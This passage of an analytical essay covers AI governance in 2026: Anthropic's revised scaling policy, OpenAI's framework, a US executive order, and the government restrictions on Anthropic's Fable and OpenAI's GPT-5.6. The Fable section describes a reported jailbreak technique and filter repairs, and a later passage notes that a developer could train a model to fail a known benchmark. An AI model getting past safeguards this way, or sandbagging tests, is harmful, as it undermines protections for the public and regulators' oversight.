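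Anthropic's safety commitments always had an exception. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 exception was much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

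Anthropic also revised the rest of the policy before it gave up the promise. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and stopped specifying its tests in advance. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning is plausible, but the change also removed a requirement that the company would have struggled to meet.

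Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had and moved the more demanding ones into a list of industry-wide recommendations. One of these is security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. It does not restore the promise, though since April the company has said it "would strongly consider pausing" in some other circumstances.

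### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This gives the trustees a veto they otherwise lack, but they may get to use it late because the company does not write a new Risk Report for each release.

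Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will try to avoid lowering a goal merely because it cannot meet it. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had started with only "moderate confidence" that it could. Its staff can evidently finish a difficult safety project without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and many of the goals it dropped from its own commitments were much harder.

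Anthropic must arrange an external review, public or private, whenever the trustees request one. Otherwise, it must do so only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report. In a public review, they publish their disagreements and say whether the company's redactions were reasonable. METR reviewed parts of the February and August reports before Anthropic had declared any model highly capable, when the policy did not yet automatically require a review.

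The automatic requirement for external review still leaves Anthropic some room. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the November securities filing, in which the company declared the automated research threshold met, with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. There, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But the automatic duty to seek external review depends on the model, so on a strict reading the filing does not trigger it. A review would then happen only if the trustees asked for one or the company chose to seek one.

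### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
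| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In terms of the payoff table, Anthropic promises to wait if B has no comparable model or is also being careful. If B is careless and close behind, Anthropic makes no such promise. This makes commercial sense and is roughly the conditional promise that worked in the example, but it depends on good information about competitors.

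Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign of Anthropic's policy and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He expects the policy's clauses about competitors to do little harm or good as written, and sees them mostly as a signal of intent. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new default therefore lets Anthropic proceed when it cannot tell what a competitor is doing, whereas the old one favoured caution.

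OpenAI's clause comes into play when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may then adjust its own requirements on four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
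4. It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Public acknowledgement is the easiest of these conditions for outsiders to check. The fourth condition is weak if OpenAI only has to be more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attacks and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still satisfy it. The third condition is stronger because attackers who moved from the rival's model to a more capable OpenAI model would increase the overall risk, although OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

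The clause was still in effect on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI judged Astra under the April 2025 framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting that framework. It is uncertain whether the clause will survive. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a looser term, under which the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework and may have changed this term.

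### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy: its staff often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The first problem arose with biological risks. Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. On the third problem, Anthropic quoted a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for a model's weights as "currently not possible".

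Anthropic also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This goes further than the payoff table, where A's decision to wait halves the expected cost of accidents even if B releases, so A loses money but still makes everyone safer. A lone pause would raise the total risk only if losing customers, staff and influence to a less careful rival led to enough harm to outweigh that reduction. That may be true with some rivals, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

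Karnofsky, who stresses that his views are his own, worries more about the promise's effect inside the company. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds might force Anthropic to pause, potentially for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. OpenAI had a similar reason to confirm Astra's rating late. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a high risk without automatically having to stop, which should make honest reporting easier.

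Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company pausing in this "grey zone" would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its competitors found it easier to raise money and recruit. He rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, much like the version of B that ignores accident costs.

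His most practical argument is that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to a runner, who does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons, which required many departments to cooperate. Its effect on security was mixed: staff concentrated on a few measures, such as limiting how much data could leave the company's network, and he fears that they neglected more ordinary weaknesses. The requirements for the next levels were so far out of reach that they gave staff little to work towards.

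Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow development significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra six months later is some evidence against his view, though it followed a serious accident and the delay was short.

### What the critics say

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. With the promise in place, releasing a poorly protected model would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a pause would have been a credible sign of danger. They doubt that people will react as strongly to a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies the release.

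They still prefer the change to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Dropping the promise openly was at least honest, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports in return.

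They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, or board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. Karnofsky's general reply to such ideas is that rigid commitments can tie staff to the wrong work. That is a fair concern about staffing levels, which may need to change as the research does, but it is a much weaker objection to board approval, which would be a small burden and would not force the company to pause.

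Others object to the broken promise itself. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. On internet forums, critics argued that a company has promised very little if it can rewrite its promise whenever it likes. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that this revision took about a year of hard work. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Such a long process makes hasty changes harder, but outsiders had no part in it. The loss of trust also weakens Amodei's Race to the Top, because recruits and customers have less reason to reward a promise if they expect the company to withdraw it.

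Williams and Freund also complain, mildly, that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it. One reader of Karnofsky's post on the Effective Altruism Forum accused him of "shirking-of-responsibility". Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave safety to the companies, and he hoped that publicly showing the gap between Anthropic's own plans and its industry-wide recommendations would make this clear.

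Anthropic has since become more outspoken. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November, he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

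*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is currently winning the race. A slower race could protect Anthropic's lead as well as the public, so the company's support for limits is weak evidence about where a legislature should set them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, when it could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, but he maintains that it works better for the leader.

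### Bad rules or unenforced ones

Anthropic seems to have written its thresholds too early, since it has kept changing them as it learned more. In 2024, it decided that an early threshold for autonomous AI did not justify stricter safeguards after all. Version 3.0 added a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Enforcement would not have fixed this, because a regulator applying the old biological threshold would have faced the same ambiguous results and might have ordered a long pause over a danger that did not exist.

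Letting a company redefine a threshold as it approaches it is still risky. In July, Anthropic decided that the automated research threshold would not apply if AI tools greatly sped up its work but overall progress stayed constant. This is defensible, because the threshold exists to catch runaway acceleration. But the change took effect only a week before the date of the models that METR thought might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The new wording may not have affected Anthropic's assessment of those models, but an outside body with a say over such changes could have told the public whether it did.

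The promise to pause failed because Anthropic expected it to become very expensive, and clearer thresholds would probably not have saved it. In the payoff table, a perfect test would show A whether its model was dangerous, but A would still earn $2 billion more by releasing it. Karnofsky did not want Anthropic to pause for years to meet the higher security standards unless the rest of the industry did the same, and he doubted that it would. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within about two years. The board could change the policy after consulting the trustees, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and gave up the promise.

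Anthropic dropped the promise before it came due, so nobody can know whether the company would have kept it. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. That timing fits his account of learning from design flaws, but it also fits the explanation that Anthropic wanted to avoid a burdensome commitment, since he could already see what keeping the promise might require. The new policy does more to fix the design flaws than to deter Anthropic from abandoning burdensome commitments. Anthropic can revise its goals often, and external reviewers can check some of its claims, but a company that falls short faces little more than embarrassment. Amodei's proposed speed limits could add a real penalty if legislators made them binding on every developer.

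## How the US executive decided on model releases in 2026

Congress had passed no law on when to hold back a dangerous AI model, so in 2026 the president, his White House staff and the heads of federal departments made those decisions. Unlike testers and lawyers, leaders at this level can decide which aim comes first when two conflict, such as protecting hospitals from hackers and staying ahead of China. They can also give a named official a job and the power to do it, and settle disputes between agencies that want the same job. They can act within hours, which no legislature can. The Trump administration acted very quickly, but it left unclear who was in charge and changed its priorities more than once.

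### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order. Anthropic announced the model in April and offered it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House first considered something much stricter. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines. The technology industry and other White House officials objected. The administration planned a signing ceremony for 21 May, with AI chief executives as guests, but cancelled it at the last minute.

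The order Trump signed on 2 June differed from a leaked draft mainly in letting the government see new models for up to 30 days before release, rather than 90. This looks like a compromise between officials who feared hackers and officials who feared losing ground to China. Neither figure seems to be based on an estimate of how long the tests would take. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, cites media reports that David Sacks helped persuade Trump to hold the order back and dropped his opposition once the review period was shortened. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March.

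The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a short procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
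3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The agencies had until 1 August to build this. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore cannot appeal under the order, though a designation does not formally oblige it to do anything.

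The procedure covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, and that many press reports wrongly described them as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a willing developer and the government could in principle restrict it to them permanently. The agencies were also to design the framework "with AI developers" and no other outside group, so the leading companies would help write the rules on who gets early access.

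The government also wants to use these models itself. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials who receive a model before anyone else can therefore consider how to use it as well as inspect it. An agency that finds a model useful for its own hacking may judge its dangers somewhat differently from an agency that only defends networks.

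Funding was another gap. The order relied on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funding for the new "clearinghouse", in which agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The clearinghouse opened in mid-July, about two weeks after its deadline.

CSIS objects that the order would put politics ahead of technical judgement by giving the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a part in designating models. Her role in the text is a little narrower than that, since the agencies consult her when they design the process, but she is not on the list of people whom the NSA director consults about a designation. CSIS also doubted that the order would change much in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release. This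 forecast was reasonable but proved wrong after ten days.

### Fable and Mythos

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials it has got past the model's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
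| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws its controls on Anthropic's models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 8 July | The administration clears a wider release of GPT-5.6 |

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and the government did not object (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days after the launch, Amazon called administration officials about a report on how to "jailbreak" the model, or get past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Axios could not explain why Amazon would damage its own investment. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon.

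The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It had watched a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

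This is a company's account of the evidence against its own product, and Anthropic was only inferring that the directive was based on the report it had read. Officials may have known more. But if the narrow jailbreak was all they had, it was very weak evidence that the model was dangerous, because such jailbreaks exist for every company's models. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that testers can find a narrow jailbreak in all of the dangerous models and 95% of the safe ones. Finding one raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 10.5%. A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence. If testers could find one in half of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones, finding one would raise the chance from 10% to 74%.

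The directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic concluded it could comply only by cutting off everyone's access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality.

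Export controls are an odd remedy for a weak safeguard, since American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. The bureau presumably used them because they were available and took effect immediately. A power designed for this problem could have let the government suspend the risky function, or require a repair by a certain date, without closing the whole Fable service, which Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

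Anthropic disputed the decision but had few practical ways to challenge it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis of most of the bureau's powers, exempts its decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, though a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. Anthropic was already in a lengthy case of this kind. In February, the Department of Defense had designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled that designation unconstitutional, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The Brennan Center reports that the export controls raised questions about whether this earlier dispute had influenced them, and that the administration's allies denied it had.

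The administration and Anthropic negotiated in private. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return "as soon as possible". Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to a weaker model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

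The administration got the repair it wanted, a new filter, in 18 days. Anthropic maintains that the technique had only ever unlocked routine defensive work. If so, the filter mostly inconveniences people trying to fix their own software. Nobody outside the negotiation can check this claim or tell whether the filter made anyone safer, because the government did not publish the original finding or the standard the filter had to meet.

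### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices wanted OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to only a few partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). One was the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the other was the Office of the National Cyber Director. They cited security concerns and were still building their framework for testing new models. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

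Officials had had longer to study GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had been previewing with the government for about a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also discussed it at the White House in early June. No report of the request mentions a jailbreak or a failed test. The offices seem to have acted out of general caution about a very capable model, which is a legitimate reason for a short delay but gives the developer nothing specific to fix.

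OpenAI complied, though it said a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch a model. The Information reports that Altman told his staff it was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. In public, he called it "bad news". OpenAI's launch post described trusted partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government" (OpenAI). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the partners, which would mean that officials decided who could use the model rather than just receiving a list. The government supported a broad launch soon afterwards as long as further testing raised no concerns.

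CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release. This intervention was probably the better of the two, because government testers worked directly with the engineers who had built the model and no customer lost a service they already relied on.

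OpenAI could legally have refused. Fortune (2026) notes that the company described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the request became public less than two weeks after the government had taken a rival's best models off the market, and any chief executive would have wondered what the government might do if they refused. OpenAI had no procedure for challenging the request, and perhaps did not want one, since a public argument could easily have lasted longer than 12 days.

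Within weeks, the administration had gone further and begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these early users themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. That may be formally true, but if a company will not launch until officials are satisfied, it in effect needs their approval.

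In both cases, the people who acted were not the ones the order had put in charge. The order makes the director of the NSA responsible for judging a model's hacking ability, but the director does not appear in the public accounts of either decision. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, yet Commerce banned Anthropic's models, lifted the ban and tested OpenAI's. Officials can't be faulted for not using the new process, which was not due until August, but they could still have consulted the people it names.

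The Fable case also suggests that the administration did not settle its internal differences before acting. Anthropic says government testers spent weeks on the model before launch, and Axios reports that nobody objected to its release. Then another part of the government banned it within a day of hearing from Amazon. The testers should have raised any doubts before 9 June, and if they had none, somebody should have asked them what they thought of Amazon's report.

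### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed it in a closed meeting at the White House. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. The White House may have called the framework finished only because the deadline had arrived.

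At the meeting, Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would not, for now, ask to test models with downloadable weights under the framework. The order contains no such exemption. One argument for the exemption is that the best open models trail the closed ones by some months, so the government will usually have seen similar abilities already. But a developer cannot withdraw an open model, whereas Anthropic withdrew a closed one in one evening. If an open model reaches the threshold first, the exemption means the government won't ask to test it, even though testing would be most useful in that case.

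Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask what standards it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right also wanted the framework published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so the companies that know the rules are mostly the biggest ones. Being left out matters less to open-source developers while they are exempt, but they have no say in rules that the government might later extend to them. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

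There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. But the order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, not the framework. Deadlines, the name of the official who decides and the consequences of a designation would be very useful to a company planning a launch and of no use to a hacker.

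Some of the unknowns also matter outside the United States. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation, so if the framework kept developers from sharing a model, the British government could lose much of its early evidence without any public announcement.

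### The testing centre and the White House

The centre that tested GPT-5.6 had unstable leadership in 2026. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The head of NIST has since served as acting director alongside his main job. A centre without a permanent director can still test models competently, but nobody there has much standing to tell a cabinet secretary that the evidence does not support a ban.

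The centre's reporting line also changed. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that around April Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly: Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three senior officials whom the administration planned in October to move to the White House would report to both men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News, citing two former officials, describes the new reporting line as informal. If a test report were changed, no document would show outsiders whether the change came from the acting director or the White House.

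On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI, and the testing centre's name, CAISSI, now includes the term. That month he also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. Trump has asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. The White House has said little about what the Force can do, and it is unclear whether the Force could hold back a model.

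Clayton's appointment answers one complaint, that no single official was in charge of AI oversight. In August, Cairncross, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it together. A coordinator can settle disputes among the three but has less power than a decision-maker, and Clayton also has to run the intelligence agencies. Unless the White House has privately changed the arrangements, the director of the NSA still decides whether to designate a model under the order.

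Critics fear that the White House might soften the centre's findings, and there is a more specific reason for this than its general closeness to the president. Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If they also supervise the testers, a tester whose results suggested that a delay had been pointless would have to tell the person who had asked for it. Testers could also face the opposite pressure, to play down worrying results, if the president wanted a model released.

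On the opposite reading, an independent centre is useless if nobody consults it. In June, the testers' knowledge of Fable apparently had little effect on the decision to ban it. Three officials working down the corridor from Cairncross could have told him the same evening whether Amazon's report described anything new. That speed is a large advantage for a government that may have one day to decide.

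Both effects are likely. If the centre resumed publishing its results, even a month late, outsiders could still check whether a decision matched the evidence while the centre's staff worked inside the White House. So far there is no publicly known case of the centre's results stopping a release that the White House wanted, or of the White House overruling those results.

The president's priorities were as unsteady as the centre's management. In June, his administration used its legal powers against one company and pressed another to delay. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, whose four points include independent audits and internal controls. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation.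 Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor the result. Companies had reason to prepare for inspection after the June events, but the September pledge suggested they would be left alone.

### The defence and its critics

The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to both protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI. The order's defenders can add that the threat was new, since no company before April had announced a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and rules from 2025 would probably not have anticipated one. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, one of the harshest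 critiques of the policy, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The order itself also has supporters. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that any workable mandatory system would need the benchmark as its foundation, because it can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It considers this foundation sturdier than President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked. This is a fair defence of the benchmark, but not of the June decisions, which officials made before the benchmark was due.

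The best argument for restricting Fable in June is that the government acted fast. If Amazon's report had described a universal jailbreak, a day's delay could have let attackers into many networks, and a government that waited for a hearing would have looked negligent. But speed also makes a mistake more harmful, and the government took about a day to restrict Fable and 18 days to restore it. A tighter arrangement could have let officials act just as fast, but ended the restriction automatically after a week unless they put their evidence in writing.

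Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the safety concerns had been predictable and that officials had dismissed them, so there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". He called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan served the other party, but the staff cuts at CISA, one of the three agencies that were to build the benchmark, support his account. The Brennan Center adds that the NSA's leadership went through a political purge in 2025. It also says that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to direct the whole government's response to AI.

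The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes any "FDA for AI", but Londoño (2026) argues in a Cato paper, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, that the White House may have built something worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals, within limits set by Congress. In June, nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to sell or what would make them safe enough. His example is strong because Anthropic had to negotiate in private over a danger that the government had never described in writing.

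Anthropic let the government test Fable and announced the launch in advance, but it still lost the model. Londoño therefore goes too far when he infers that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Center for American Progress similarly claims that the administration is punishing companies that do not comply. Developers may find Anthropic's case more worrying than retaliation, since they cannot avoid the same outcome by cooperating.

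The liberal Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. On the day GPT-5.6 was released, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said that events had confirmed an earlier warning that the order would create an involuntary licensing regime. The label fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for clearance and received it, but it fits Astra less well because OpenAI slowed that model on its own initiative and informed the White House.

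The Center worries more about abuse. Without public rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company's release while allowing a rival's in which his family had invested. The Center presents these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened. But the risk is a reason to keep a public record of how trusted partners are chosen, even if the benchmark stays secret. The Center wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it lost Fable, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law. Conner, who raised the questions about the unpublished framework,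 also wrote the Center's analysis, so both pieces reflect the views of one critic.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Delays of 12 and 18 days are too short to slow research much. The damage to sales may last longer, because foreign customers have now seen that Washington can cut off an American model in an evening, which it cannot do to a Chinese model they have downloaded.

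The Brennan Center is more concerned with who influences these decisions. Sacks appears to have helped shorten the review window from outside the White House, and some AI developers have donated to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions. The Fable ban, too, began with a call from a company. Such a tip can be accurate and useful whatever the caller's motives, but someone in government must be able to check it before acting. The Brennan Center also asked in June what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the tests were finished, or if the government and the developer still disagreed about the results. The order does not cover either case, and only the administration and the companies it has briefed know whether the framework does.

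## Public rules already written down

The White House has kept its framework for new models secret, but several other rules on AI risk are public. California, New York and the European Union have laws on the most capable models, and the US budget office has a memo on how federal agencies may use AI.

| Rule | Who is covered | Who checks | Largest penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 2026 |
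| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" models | Developers of models above $10^{25}$ operations, or that the Commission designates | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
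| Memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Each agency's chief AI officer, the budget office | The agency must stop using the AI | Yes, with a deadline of April 2026 |

### California

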